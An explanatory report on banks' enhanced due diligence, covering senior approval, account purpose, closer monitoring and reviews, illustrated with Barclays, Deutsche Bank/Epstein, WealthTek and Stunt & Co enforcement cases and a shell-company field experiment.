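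The approver writes down the reasons for the decision, including any disagreement with the compliance officer. One page is enough. Without this record, the next reviewer cannot tell whether the facts that justified the decision still hold, and a supervisor can see that someone signed but not why.

Finally, the bank gives the conditions to the relationship manager and to the staff who examine alerts on the account, and builds them into the monitoring software where it can. It keeps them at the front of the file so that a new manager will see them. A few months later, someone from outside both teams checks several payments to see whether anyone applied the conditions. Senior management has to approve the account before the first deposit, because otherwise the bank could already be holding the customer's money when it discovers a problem.

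### Barclays and the £1.88 billion transaction

In 2011 and 2012, Barclays arranged an investment of £1.88 billion for several extremely rich politically exposed persons. It was the largest deal of its kind that the bank had carried out for individuals. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK banks conduct their business, later examined how Barclays had accepted these clients. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2015) imposed a penalty of £72,069,400. Of this, £52.3 million was the revenue Barclays had made from the deal, and £19.8 million was a fine, after a 30% discount for settling early. The FCA did not find that the money was criminal or that any crime took place, and it did not criticize the clients.

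UK law at the time required senior management's approval for these clients. Barclays normally obtained it in two parts. The front office, which deals with clients and brings in revenue, confirmed that the client had a good reputation and a legitimate, documented source of wealth. Compliance staff then checked that the front office had put the client in the right risk category, and confirmed the decision to go ahead.

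The clients wanted secrecy, and Barclays agreed to pay them up to £37.7 million if it failed to keep their identities confidential. It left their names off its computer systems and put some of the papers in a safe bought for the purpose, which few employees knew about. It also set aside parts of its usual approval process without adequately replacing them.

Several senior managers at Barclays endorsed the deal, but they had no shared understanding of who was approving the clients, and nobody had knowingly taken on the risk. FCA interviewees named five different people as having given part of the front office's approval. The people listed as approvers in the bank's computer system did not know they were listed, did not accept that they were responsible, and did not know who the clients were.

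The front office assumed that the legal and compliance departments were assessing the risk. Those departments confirmed that the checks were adequate and the wealth legitimate, but only after the money had arrived and with limited information. They also did not know what senior managers had learned while negotiating with the clients.

During the negotiations, the clients first proposed that one of them receive a share of the proceeds in return for services, without contributing any capital. Barclays drew up questions about those services, then dropped the questions when the clients changed the arrangement. The clients also asked the bank to pay tens of millions of dollars to a third party, but withdrew the request when the bank asked why. Both proposals may have had innocent explanations, but Barclays did not get them. Its staff did not want to "irritate" the clients with repeated requests,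 and one manager hoped to "race this through".

Barclays would typically have taken one or more further steps with clients like these, such as referring the case to a risk committee. It did not consult the committee this time. Some of the committee's members knew about the transaction, but they were helping to arrange it.

The Barclays case is evidence against handing the decision to compliance as a remedy. The bank more or less did that, and the FCA objected because the front office knew the clients and was supposed to be accountable for them. Compliance staff are independent, but they rely on what others tell them. A good approval needs the front office's knowledge in the file and someone else's judgment about what it means.

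### Deutsche Bank and Jeffrey Epstein

Deutsche Bank agreed on 6 July 2020 to pay $150 million in a settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services, according to Willkie's *Deutsche Bank settles AML failings with New York state regulators* (2020). The settlement covered the bank's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein and two foreign banks, Danske Bank Estonia and FBME, so the $150 million was not solely a fine over Epstein. Berthelsen (2020) reported in *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* that JPMorgan had cut ties with all three clients before Deutsche Bank got into trouble over them.

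Epstein's case differs legally from the Barclays one. He was an American who held no public office, so neither FATF's compulsory measures for foreign politically exposed persons nor the US private banking rule applied to him. Deutsche Bank chose to rate him high-risk and labeled him an "Honorary PEP" because he knew senior politicians. Its own policy, rather than the law, required a committee to consider clients who might damage its reputation. Axios' *Deutsche Bank pays New York $150 million for dealings with Jeffrey Epstein* (2020) reports that the regulator's superintendent faulted the bank for failing to monitor customers it had itself called high-risk.

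In 2013, a relationship manager proposed Epstein as a client who might bring in $2–4 million a year. A memo to senior managers listed his conviction for soliciting a minor for prostitution, his prison sentence and 17 settlements with people who had accused him. According to Denis O'Connor, writing for the compliance firm KYC360, a senior manager then spoke informally to the bank's US general counsel and its US head of compliance, and sent an email approving Epstein in principle. A compliance officer relied on that email to allow the accounts, without speaking to any of the senior people involved. Nobody took the case to the reputational risk committee.

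Sharife (2026) reports in *Suspicious Epstein payments double previously known figure, Deutsche Bank leak shows* that internal documents confirm approval came from the highest levels.

The email allowed the bank to go ahead only "so long as nothing further is identified" in its checks. In October 2013, a compliance officer found that a beneficiary of one of Epstein's trusts had been publicly accused of being his co-conspirator. Lazarus (2026) recounts in *The Butterfly Trust* that an employee on the relationship team replied that no court had tried or convicted her, and that the bank cleared the alert by relying on the original email, even though the email's condition was no longer met. Over the next five years, Epstein used the trust's account and others to send the beneficiaries more than 120 payments, worth $2.65 million.

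The committee finally considered Epstein in January 2015, after new allegations appeared in the press. Bank executives had met him at his home for about 15 minutes, and he had denied everything. They made no record at the time and did not check what he told them, according to Levine, a former senior enforcement official at the New York regulator, in *Deutsche Bank Sanctioned in Connection with Jeffrey Epstein Banking Relationship*. The committee let the relationship continue and kept no minutes, although bank policy required them. One member wrote in an email afterwards that another had "noted a number of recent sizable deals".

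The committee attached three conditions. The first allowed transactions without compliance's prior approval unless they were suspicious, unusual, exceptionally large or novel in structure. After a member emailed them to senior colleagues, the conditions reached the bank's US chief executive, but not the managers who dealt with Epstein every day. A new relationship manager who took over in 2016 saw in the file that the committee had discussed Epstein, but did not learn what it had decided.

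A compliance officer did know about the first condition but mistakenly thought it made a transaction acceptable if it resembled Epstein's earlier ones. He passed this interpretation to the team that examined alerts. In March 2017, an employee closed an alert about payments to a Russian model and a publicity agent because such activity was "normal for this client". This interpretation lets a client make any payment look acceptable by repeating it often enough. Levine notes that neither a compliance review nor an internal audit caught the mistake.

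Deutsche Bank had similar trouble ending the relationship. It told Epstein in December 2018 that it was closing his accounts and, Lazarus reports, gave him until the end of February. His relationship manager then agreed to extensions, and the last accounts closed on 9 July 2019, three days after Epstein's arrest. The bank says it worked to move his assets out in the months after the notice, and a source inside the bank told Lazarus that little or no money remained by May. Even so, leaving the timing of the exit to the relationship manager was a mistake.

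### Whether approval restrains a profitable deal

Critics of senior sign-off can argue that it becomes a formality when the client is profitable, or gives cover to people who already want to say yes. Both cases support them. At Barclays, approval was a formality, since the recorded approvers did not know they had given it. At Deutsche Bank, approval was arguably worse than none. Without it, a compliance officer who found an alleged co-conspirator in October 2013 would have needed somebody to decide whether that was acceptable. Instead, the relationship team could point to an email carrying the authority of the general counsel and the head of compliance.

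In *Deutsche Bank and Jeffrey Epstein's ghost* (Lazarus, 2025), a former Deutsche Bank executive defended the process. Staff gave those two people everything they could find, and the two judged it acceptable. The executive thought the bank was meant to handle it this way, even though the conclusion proved wrong. This is partly fair, because senior people can read a complete file and still misjudge the client. But the bank's policy called for the committee to see this case in 2013, and it didn't.

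The incentives are also poor. By the relationship manager's estimate, Epstein's business would have brought in $10–20 million over five years. Deutsche Bank later paid $75 million to his victims, on top of the share of its New York penalty attributable to him. The bank lost far more than it stood to earn, but the revenue came in immediately, while the penalties came years later and fell mostly on shareholders. Anat Admati, a finance professor at Stanford, told Lazarus that bankers who bring in such business often face very little downside.

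Personal accountability rules are meant to change that. Since March 2016, UK banks have had to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and the FCA can discipline a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This should make confusion like that at Barclays less likely, and it gives managers a reason to ask what they are signing. The 2015 penalty fell only on the bank, but Singapore's 2025 bans and reprimands show that a supervisor can penalise individuals too.

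Stempel (2022) reported that a court in a US shareholder lawsuit found the complaint adequately alleged that two Deutsche Bank executives, Sewing and Cryan, personally knew of deficiencies in the bank's customer checks. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not establish that the allegation was true.

It's hard to tell how much these rules help. A manager who fears punishment may think harder about the client, or may just want more paperwork to protect themselves. The FCA (2025) has since fined Barclays another £42 million for poor handling of financial crime risks.

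Another reply is to separate the approver from sales. Witnesses in the Epstein litigation said Deutsche Bank's committee consisted mainly of business-side people, and one former banker told Lazarus that commercial leaders could not judge such a case dispassionately. Separation is a good idea, but independent staff also need the power to block a client. In the Danske Estonia part of the New York case, an experienced and high-ranking compliance officer recommended closing the account, but Deutsche Bank kept it. Prickett (2026) reports in *Deutsche Bank overrode compliance concerns to increase business with Russian oligarchs* that journalists working from leaked internal documents have since alleged the same of other clients. In a workable arrangement, the front office would vouch for the facts, compliance could block the client, and only a committee with no stake in the revenue could overrule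 compliance.

Banks should also record refusals. One executive told Lazarus that they had not been comfortable approving Epstein and had passed the decision up to their superiors, who went ahead. If a refusal only sends the file to the next person, the client needs just one approval. The reasons for a refusal should therefore stay in the file, and anyone who overrides it should have to answer them in writing. The record would also help a supervisor judge whether approval works in general. Enforcement cases cannot show this, because the regulator has nothing to punish when an approver keeps a launderer out. If an approver has accepted all 300 clients they reviewed, the supervisor should at least ask why, though relationship managers may be dropping the worst candidates before the approver sees a file.

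The record should also include withdrawn requests. In January 2016, Epstein's accountant asked Deutsche Bank to open an account for his charity, and the committee's secretary ordered an outside report on Epstein. When the relationship team asked for more information, the accountant replied that Epstein had resigned from the charity and no longer needed the account. The bank then dropped the report, although it still held dozens of his other accounts.

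## Asking what the account is for

An approver can't set sensible conditions on an account without knowing what the customer wants it for. Under two of FATF's measures, the bank gets more information on the intended nature of the relationship, meaning how the customer will use the account and for what amounts, and finds out the reasons for particular transactions.

Both measures are compulsory in the UK for customers from call-for-action countries, but the US private banking rule requires only the first. Both are optional for most other high-risk customers, though UK and EU banks must still examine the purpose of an unusual transaction.

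### From a general answer to a specific one

Banks ask every customer about the purpose of the account. AMLA's draft standard of February 2026 lists five topics: the purpose of the relationship, the amounts involved, where the money comes from, where it will go, and the customer's business or occupation. The bank covers these "where necessary", and one detail on each is enough. For a company, a bank employee could meet the standard by writing "to pay suppliers, €3 million a year, business revenue, Vietnam, furniture".

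That is too vague for a high-risk company, because almost any payment to Vietnam would fit it. The bank needs answers it can check, so it might ask:

- how much money will come in and go out each month, and in roughly how many payments;
- who the largest customers and suppliers are, and which countries they are in;
- what the company sells, and at what sort of price;
- whether anyone else, such as an agent or a related company, will pay or receive money on its behalf;
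- why it wants this bank, where else it has accounts, and whether another bank has turned it away.

Most companies have an ordinary reason for wanting an account at a particular bank, such as cheaper foreign exchange. But some apply because their old bank dropped them, as JPMorgan had dropped Epstein. Others spread their business over several banks so that no single bank sees all of it.

If an EU bank chooses to seek more information on the intended nature of the relationship, Article 26 of AMLA's draft requires that the information allow it to do at least one of three things: satisfy itself that the information it holds is authentic and accurate, satisfy itself that the destination of the money fits the stated purpose and the customer's risk profile, or assess whether the expected transactions fit the customer's declared business or wealth. The bank can ask about the customer's own key customers,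 contracts and business partners. Because one of the three is enough, a bank could confirm that a supply contract is genuine without considering whether the company is big enough to fulfil it, though a careful bank would do all three.

Banks should consider what they already hold before requesting similar information again, according to the draft's recitals, reproduced in AMLA's *RTS on customer due diligence* (2026). This spares customers some paperwork, but information adequate for one account may not be enough for another, as Barclays found with WealthTek.

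### A profile for an import company

In the earlier example of the furniture importer owned by two sisters, the bank's standard record showed only that the company would pay factories abroad and receive money from shops at home. Suppose the bank now rates the company high-risk, partly because it buys some of its stock through an agent in Hong Kong. The sisters say they expect to receive €600,000 a month.

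The company register shows that the business exists and how long it has traded. The business's filed accounts show sales of €3 million last year, before sales tax. With tax at 20%, the shops would have paid €3.6 million, or €300,000 a month, which is half of what the sisters told the bank. The sisters explain that a chain of shops will start buying from them in September, and they produce a contract worth €1.2 million a year including tax. That adds €100,000 a month. The remaining €200,000 is business they hope to win, so the bank leaves it out.

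An optimistic forecast is normal in a business plan, but if the bank recorded it as the account's expected activity, at least €200,000 a month unrelated to furniture could pass through without exceeding the forecast.

The bank also checks whether a company of this size could handle the trade. The company spends €150,000 a month on stock, and its invoices show that a container of furniture costs about €30,000, so about five containers should arrive each month. Shipping documents show 14 in the last three months. A bank employee visits the warehouse and finds room for about 15 containers of furniture. The company has eight employees, which also seems reasonable.

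The bank can now write a profile of expected activity:

| Monthly flow | Until August | From September | Other party | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales receipts | €300,000 in | €400,000 in | About 40 shops at home, then the new chain as well | Filed accounts; contract with the chain |
| Stock bought directly | €100,000 out | €150,000 out | One factory in Vietnam | Supply contract; shipping documents |
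| Stock bought through the agent | €50,000 out | €50,000 out | The agent in Hong Kong | Agency contract; confirmation from the second factory |
| Freight, duty and sales tax | €70,000 out | €95,000 out | Shipping company; customs and tax authorities | Invoices; tax returns |
| Wages and rent | €55,000 out | €60,000 out | Employees; landlord | Payroll; lease |
| Left over | €25,000 | €45,000 | None | Last year's profit of €300,000, from the filed accounts |

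The bank also records the company's statement that it never takes cash. The figures are estimates, and sofa sales in a good month might exceed them. But the record is specific enough for an employee who has never met the sisters to recognize that a payment from a car dealer in Belgium is unusual.

### Reasons for particular transactions

The payments to Hong Kong need a separate explanation, because the money goes to a company that doesn't make furniture. The sisters say their second factory is too small to handle exports. The agent inspects the goods, fills the containers and keeps 5% of the price. The bank reads the agency contract and finds the agent in Hong Kong's company register. It also contacts the factory, using details it has looked up itself because a telephone number supplied by the sisters might belong to anyone.

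Article 28 of AMLA's draft applies when a bank chooses to make this kind of inquiry. The information should help the bank assess whether the reason is credible, whether the customer's transactions as a whole fit its activities and turnover, or what risks the other parties to the transaction pose, including any intermediaries.

Suppose the company later asks to send €90,000 to a machinery dealer in Turkey. A furniture importer has no obvious use for machinery. If the sisters explain that they want to assemble tables at the warehouse, the bank can ask for the dealer's quotation and check that the machine does that job. If they say only that it is an investment, the bank still doesn't know why the company needs the machinery.

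### WealthTek and the public register

Some businesses also need legal permission, and a bank that doesn't check for it may open an account the customer isn't allowed to use. Barclays opened such an account for WealthTek, a British investment firm, after accepting the firm's description without checking its permission. In July 2025 the FCA announced £42 million in fines against Barclays, including about £3.1 million for this case. The case concerned standard due diligence, which requires a bank to understand an account's purpose even for an ordinary customer.

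WealthTek had held a business account with Barclays since 2010. In January 2021 it asked for a client account, which holds money belonging to a customer's own clients. According to the FCA's notice, WealthTek told its relationship director that it was a fund manager, that it received clients' money and paid it out the same day, and that its name and FCA registration were about to change.

Barclays classified its business customers by industry, and only customers with certain industry codes were eligible for a client account. WealthTek had the code for accounting services. The relationship director asked for it to be changed to the code for fund managers, and Barclays opened the account. The bank's procedures didn't require documents to support a code, or any other check specific to client accounts. So Barclays' only evidence that WealthTek should have a client account was a code based on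 WealthTek's own description of itself.

Barclays did not ask what the account was for, the types of clients whose money would go into it, or the likely level of transactions. Its group-wide policy required staff to establish the purpose and the types of clients, but the account-opening procedures omitted this requirement.

Barclays also did not check the Financial Services Register, the FCA's public record of what authorized firms may do. The register clearly showed that WealthTek could control client money but not hold it. Mention of a change in registration might have prompted someone to check. Over about the next 27 months, WealthTek's clients paid more than £34 million into the account.

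Barclays found weaknesses in its procedures in 2020 and reported them to the FCA, but it was slow to fix them. From September 2021 it sent applicants for new client accounts a questionnaire about the account's purpose and their clients. It did not add a question about permission to hold client funds, or require staff to check a "yes" against the register, until May 2022.

In July 2022, Barclays gave WealthTek 30 days to complete the questionnaire. The bank received a partly completed one in March 2023 and decided on 25 April to close the account, 19 days after WealthTek had gone into administration. Barclays could have discovered the main problem without WealthTek's cooperation, because the information was public.

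Barclays agreed to pay £6.3 million to WealthTek clients who could not recover all their money. The FCA has charged WealthTek's principal partner with offences including fraud and money laundering, and the trial is due in September 2027. A register check would have kept this account from opening, but it is much less useful against a firm that has permission to hold client money and intends to steal it.

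### The UK's rules on pooled accounts

Since 30 June 2026, UK law has required banks to ask about purpose whenever they open a pooled account, which mixes the money of several of the customer's clients. Solicitors and letting agents often use such accounts. Under *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, the bank must:

- take reasonable measures to understand the account's purpose and how the customer proposes to use it;
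- satisfy itself that this fits what it knows about the customer's business and risk, and update its due diligence if it isn't satisfied;
- assess the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing, and take reasonable steps to manage it, after considering whether to impose controls on the account.

*The new rules for Pooled Client Accounts*, a commentary on an earlier draft, gives the example of restricting which types of client may have money in the account. For instance, a bank could let a law firm hold deposits for house purchases but not money for offshore companies.

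The customer must tell the bank on request whose money is in the account, and must keep records of each payment for five years. Lawyers may withhold legally privileged information.

These duties apply to new pooled accounts in general and are not enhanced due diligence. The bank can adjust its measures where the risk is low. HM Treasury wanted to make pooled accounts easier to get, but lawyers feared an early draft would make it harder. The Treasury therefore kept a simplified route for low-risk customers who are subject to money laundering rules and can identify their clients on request.

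The regulations don't explicitly require the bank to check that the customer is allowed to hold client money. A bank that trusted its own industry code for the customer, as Barclays did, might think a fund manager's request for a pooled account fitted what it knew. Guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a body of UK financial trade associations, is more helpful because it advises firms to make sure there is no legal barrier to providing the product. But the FCA notes that this guidance was already in force when Barclays opened WealthTek's account, so banks would do better to make the register check a fixed step.

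### When the stated purpose is false

A dishonest customer can learn what a plausible purpose looks like. Someone who wants to launder money through a furniture company can copy a real importer's prices, rent a warehouse and bring in a few containers. They can also provide genuine contracts with shops, then use the account for something else. Checks made before the account opens catch careless lies, such as claimed sales that the company's filed accounts contradict, but they may not catch a customer who has prepared this carefully.

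The best reason to ask anyway is that a specific answer limits what the customer can do later without attracting attention. If the sisters have said their money comes from 40 furniture shops at home, a €250,000 transfer from a foreign property company doesn't fit that answer, and the bank can ask why. The same transfer would be consistent with an answer like "general trading". A false answer may also help investigators later, because the bank will have a record of what the customer said and when.

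This works only if the bank compares later payments with the profile, and even then it won't catch a launderer whose payments fit the profile. The sisters could overpay the Hong Kong agent by €10,000 a month and have the agent pass the extra to someone else, and the totals would look normal. To detect this, the bank would have to compare the agent's prices with what other importers pay. Still, a criminal would need more than 40 years to move €5 million at that rate, or would have to give the bank a reason for larger payments.

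## Closer monitoring and more frequent review

Once an account is open, the bank monitors payments as they pass through it and periodically checks whether the customer's file is still accurate. AMLA (2026) counts both as ongoing monitoring. Every customer gets some of each, and high-risk customers should get more.

FATF's standard and UK law require closer monitoring of every higher-risk customer, and the US private banking rule requires it for senior foreign political figures. The EU's regulation lists it as an optional measure in Article 34(4), but Article 29 makes the measures on that list compulsory for customers from countries that the European Commission has designated as high-risk.

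### More controls, applied earlier

UK industry guidance, quoted by the FCA, describes enhanced monitoring as "increasing the number and timing of controls applied" and selecting patterns of transactions to examine. The wording is clumsy, since nobody can increase a timing. A control here is any check that can flag or stop a payment, and the bank is supposed to use more of them, more often or sooner. It might:

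- lower the amount at which its software raises an alert;
- hold certain payments until an employee has looked at them, including any that would break a condition set at approval;
- send all the account's alerts to one named analyst who has read the file;
- search for a pattern that would be odd for this customer, such as money that arrives from a stranger and leaves within days.

Take the furniture importer again, whose profile shows about 40 shops paying in €300,000 a month. Suppose the bank's standard setting raises an alert when a single payment exceeds €150,000, or when a month's receipts are more than 50% above the expected figure. The enhanced setting raises one when a payment exceeds €30,000 and the other party is not in the profile, or when receipts are more than 20% above the expected figure. By 25 May, the shops have paid in €295,000, which is normal. The account also shows four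 other payments that month:

| Date | Payment | Standard setting | Enhanced setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | €24,000 in, from a villa rental firm in Spain | No alert | No alert |
| 12 May | €26,000 in, from the same firm | No alert | No alert |
| 14 May | €45,000 out, to a boat dealer | No alert | Alert: over €30,000, and the dealer is not in the profile |
| 26 May | €22,000 in, from the villa rental firm | No alert | Alert: receipts reach €367,000, above the limit of €360,000 |

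The first alert is more useful if the bank holds the payment, because the €45,000 then stays in the account while the analyst asks why a furniture company is paying a boat dealer. Without the hold, the money would be gone by the time an analyst saw the alert a week later.

The named analyst matters more for the second alert. In a shared queue, that alert might go to a colleague who sees receipts 2% over a limit, assumes sofa sales were strong in May and closes it. The named analyst, having handled the first alert, would recognize the villa rental firm.

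If sales are normal, a launderer who knew the enhanced limits could still bring in €60,000 a month of outside money by keeping each payment small, compared with €150,000 under the standard limits. Searching for patterns helps because a rule that flags money from outside the profile when it leaves within three days would work for small amounts too.

### False alerts and the people who read them

Lower limits also catch more innocent payments. The villa rental firm may simply be buying beds.

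The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, which suggests that around 96% of alerts led to no report. That figure is a rough measure of false alerts, because several alerts can feed into one report and an analyst can wrongly close an alert that should have been reported. Among institutions that kept count, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports, though it can use a report without contacting the bank.

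The staff cost is easy to underestimate. If a bank has 2,000 high-risk customers who each set off two alerts a month, and each alert takes half an hour to review, the bank needs 2,000 hours of work a month, or about 13 full-time analysts. If lower limits double the number of alerts, it needs about 27 analysts or has to cut the time per alert to 15 minutes. Cutting the time is cheaper, but the work gets worse, and people outside the team may not notice for a long time.

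A bank can also make time for closer monitoring by giving less time to low-risk customers. A proposed US rule on anti-money-laundering programs would have banks direct more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and less toward lower-risk ones, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, provided the bank has classified its customers' risk correctly.

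Some banks now use machine learning to generate alerts. In 2023, Google Cloud launched software that gives each customer a risk score based on many features of their transactions, instead of raising an alert whenever a payment crosses a fixed limit. Google reported that HSBC, an early user, found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity with over 60% fewer alerts. With a score, the same €45,000 payment to a boat dealer can count as normal for a marina and unusual for a furniture importer. Enhanced monitoring then means investigating high-risk customers at a lower score than others. But software trained on past investigations can repeat the investigators' mistakes. If they routinely dismissed a certain kind of payment, the software will probably score it as harmless.

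As of 2026, language models can also do much of the reading that takes up the analyst's half hour. They can search the file, look up the boat dealer in a company register, compare the payment with the profile and draft a note. If that cut the work to ten minutes, the imaginary bank could handle twice the alerts with about nine analysts. However, a busy analyst may accept a well-written draft without checking it. The model also can't consider a warning that nobody has entered in the bank's systems, which was a large part of the problem in the Stunt & Co case described below.

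### Review by calendar and review after an event

A periodic review happens on a set schedule. The bank checks whether the customer's owners or business have changed, whether the past year's payments fit the customer's profile, and whether the risk rating is still right. An event-driven review happens when the bank learns something new about the customer, such as a change of owner or a police inquiry.

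Article 26 of the European Union's regulation requires both. Banks may leave no more than one year between updates for higher-risk customers who are subject to enhanced due diligence, and no more than five years for everyone else. These are maximum intervals, and the bank should choose shorter ones where the risk calls for it. Whatever the schedule, it must also review a customer's information when:

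- the customer's relevant circumstances change;
- the bank becomes aware of a relevant fact about the customer;
- the bank has a legal duty to contact the customer that year, either to review information on beneficial owners or to comply with EU rules on sharing tax information.

According to Schoonewille (2026), in *AMLR Ahead*, AMLA indicated at a public hearing that it did not expect banks to have updated every existing file by July 2027, when the regulation applies, and banks should start with their high-risk customers.

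AMLA had to issue guidelines on monitoring by 10 July 2026. It published them on 2 December (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*). The June draft covered periodic and event-driven reviews together, as two ways of keeping customer information up to date (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

Periodic reviews can miss anything that starts and finishes between them. If criminals buy a company a month after its annual review, they have eleven months before the next one and may need the account for only four. The reviews also tend to become routine. An employee with 30 files due this week may email each customer to ask whether anything has changed, and a dishonest customer will say no.

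Event-driven review is faster, but it works only if the bank hears about the event and someone recognizes that it matters. It also tends to miss slow changes. If the importer's receipts grew by 5% every month, they would be 80% higher after a year, although no single month would look very different from the one before. At an annual review, a reviewer who compared the receipts with the original profile would see the change clearly. A high-risk customer therefore needs both kinds of review.

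### The US proposal on ownership checks

For American banks, the opening of a new account has been a third trigger for checking a customer's file. A 2016 rule required a bank to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened another account, even if the bank had checked them the week before. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) lifted this requirement in an order of 13 February 2026, as described in Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026).

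On 17 November, FinCEN proposed to write the change into the regulation itself, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Comments are due by 19 January 2027. As under the February order, a bank would have to identify and verify the owners in only three situations:

- the company opens its first account;
- the bank learns facts that reasonably call its existing information into question;
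- the bank's own risk-based procedures call for a new check.

The proposal concerns standard due diligence on companies, so it would not remove any enhanced measure. Gayed (2026) points out in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* that it would also let banks keep checking at every new account. Other, more contentious parts would confirm that banks may ask about beneficial owners' immigration status and permission to work where the risk warrants it, and would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number.

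How much work the change saves is uncertain. Gayed reports FinCEN's estimate that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the 14,554 institutions the rule covers. FinCEN assumed that each institution opens 1.5 such accounts per business day, and it concedes that this assumption rests on limited information. The total also includes first accounts, which would still require the check.

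WilmerHale argues that collecting the same information from the same customer again has little value. That is true for most companies, because their owners haven't changed, but the repeated check sometimes gave a bank the chance to discover a change nobody had mentioned. Suppose a high-risk company's owner sells it in March and the company opens a savings account in June. The bank would have asked in June who owned the company under the old rule, but under the proposal it might not ask until its next periodic review, unless it had already heard about the sale.

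A US bank is also less likely to hear about the sale from the government. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, notes that the administration has eliminated most US reporting of beneficial ownership. EU banks have to consult central ownership registers when they verify a company's owners. The simplest remedy for a US bank would be to use the third situation on the list and require, in its own procedures, a new ownership check whenever a high-risk company opens an account.

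### Barclays and Stunt & Co

In July 2025, the FCA announced £42 million in fines against Barclays, of which £39.3 million concerned a gold company, Stunt & Co. Barclays had rated the company low-risk for years despite repeated warnings, several of them from the police.

Stunt & Co opened its account with Barclays in January 2015. Its application described the business as gold refining and trading, with an expected turnover of £3 million and no trade outside the EU. Less than two weeks later, the company told the bank that it planned to buy gold in West Africa and sell it to rich customers in the Middle East. Under its own policy, Barclays should have applied enhanced due diligence. Instead it kept the company's low risk rating and classified it as a jewelry retailer. A high risk rating would have led to an annual review.

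In July 2015, the company began receiving money from Fowler Oldfield, a British jewelry business that did not bank with Barclays. By early October, the company had received 105 payments worth £8.9 million, nearly three times the turnover it had forecast for a year. The bank's software raised no alert. Nor did it raise one on 31 December, when Fowler Oldfield sent £1 million in a single payment, ten times its largest previous payment. By August 2016, Fowler Oldfield had made 561 payments worth £46.8 million in total, including 361 of exactly £100,000.

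Barclays began an event-driven review in January 2016, after press articles questioned where James Stunt, the owner of Stunt & Co, had got his wealth. The relationship director asked Stunt & Co for Fowler Oldfield's audited accounts, its anti-money-laundering procedures and proof that it had passed tax inspections. He received unaudited accounts, two directors' driving licenses, a certificate of a change of name and a tax form that classified the supposed gold dealer as a retailer of food, drink or tobacco. Nobody at Barclays followed up on the tax form or the missing documents. The bank completed the review a year later and left the risk rating at low.

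The warnings from outside became much stronger in August 2016. Within two weeks, Barclays received two court orders for information about Stunt & Co's accounts. Between the two orders, law enforcement sent Barclays a request explaining that the police suspected Fowler Oldfield of laundering money. Fowler Oldfield had been depositing huge amounts of cash, some of it with a "prominent smell", and Stunt & Co was one of the three main recipients of its transfers. In September, the police raided both companies' offices and arrested 12 people at Fowler Oldfield.

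The team that handled the law enforcement request found 20 Barclays customers who had dealt with Fowler Oldfield. It did not finish analyzing their accounts because it was short of staff. It also did not record the request on any system that other relevant staff could see, although the request allowed the bank to share the information internally. A second team, which was reviewing Stunt & Co because of the court orders and the raids, never learned of the request.

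That second team reported in March 2017 that the payments were consistent with what the bank knew about the company. By then, much of that information had come from the company itself, which had announced a joint venture with Fowler Oldfield in October 2015, after the first £8.9 million had arrived. The team noted the round sums but did not ask about them. It also noted the raids, but did not mention that they concerned money laundering or had led to arrests. It recommended no further action.

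Barclays received nine more court orders between 2017 and 2020, including one that froze the accounts in August 2018. Under a policy in force since January 2017, it had to consider a review after each financial crime order, but it did not change the company's risk rating in response to any of them. Because the company was rated low-risk, Barclays also did not carry out a periodic review in 2018 or 2019. It began a serious investigation only in March 2021, when the FCA announced criminal charges against NatWest, Fowler Oldfield's bank.

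The FCA considers that the £46.8 million was the proceeds of crime. Two directors of Fowler Oldfield were convicted of money laundering in March 2025 and, as the FCA notes, were sentenced to more than 10 and more than 11 years in prison. A court acquitted Stunt of laundering the money his company received, on the basis that he neither knew nor suspected it was criminal.

The police warnings came too late to keep most of this money out, because the payments stopped that same month. The better chance was in January 2016, when about £20 million had arrived and nearly £27 million was still to come. A bank that had held further payments from then until it received the missing documents could have stopped more than half of the total.

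The later warnings still mattered, because Barclays had other customers who had dealt with Fowler Oldfield, and it did not review them until 2021. The bank also used the risk rating to decide both how closely to watch the account and how often to review the file, so one wrong rating weakened both. It would be safer to raise the rating automatically after any police request or court order about suspected laundering, and to require written reasons from someone outside the relationship team before lowering it again.

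## How well banks carry out the measures, and what they cost customers

The Barclays and Deutsche Bank cases show how a measure can fail, but evidence from many banks is more useful for judging how often that happens. Such evidence can address whether banks carry out the measures, whether the measures distinguish risky customers from safe ones, or whether they reduce crime, and answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a bank that demands the same documents from everyone carries out its measures thoroughly but doesn't learn which customers are risky. There is very little evidence that the measures reduce crime, because researchers and supervisors have mostly recorded what banks do, not how much money criminals launder.

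### An experiment with 5,000 banks

In *Banking bad?* (2024), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether banks treat risky customers differently. They formed shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, and emailed banks around the world to ask for accounts on the companies' behalf. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), describes the design in more detail.

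Each company's country of incorporation signaled its risk. Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested tax evasion, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Each email described a consultancy that wanted an account for international transfers, and asked about the account's cost, the time needed to open it and the documents required. The stated revenue was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Half the emails also contained extra language, such as a statement that the owner insisted on secrecy. About 5,000 banks received three emails each, three months apart. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so differences in the replies should come from the emails and not from the banks.

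They sorted the results into four groups: no reply, a refusal, an offer that required proof of the beneficial owner's identity, and an offer that required no such proof, which broke international rules.

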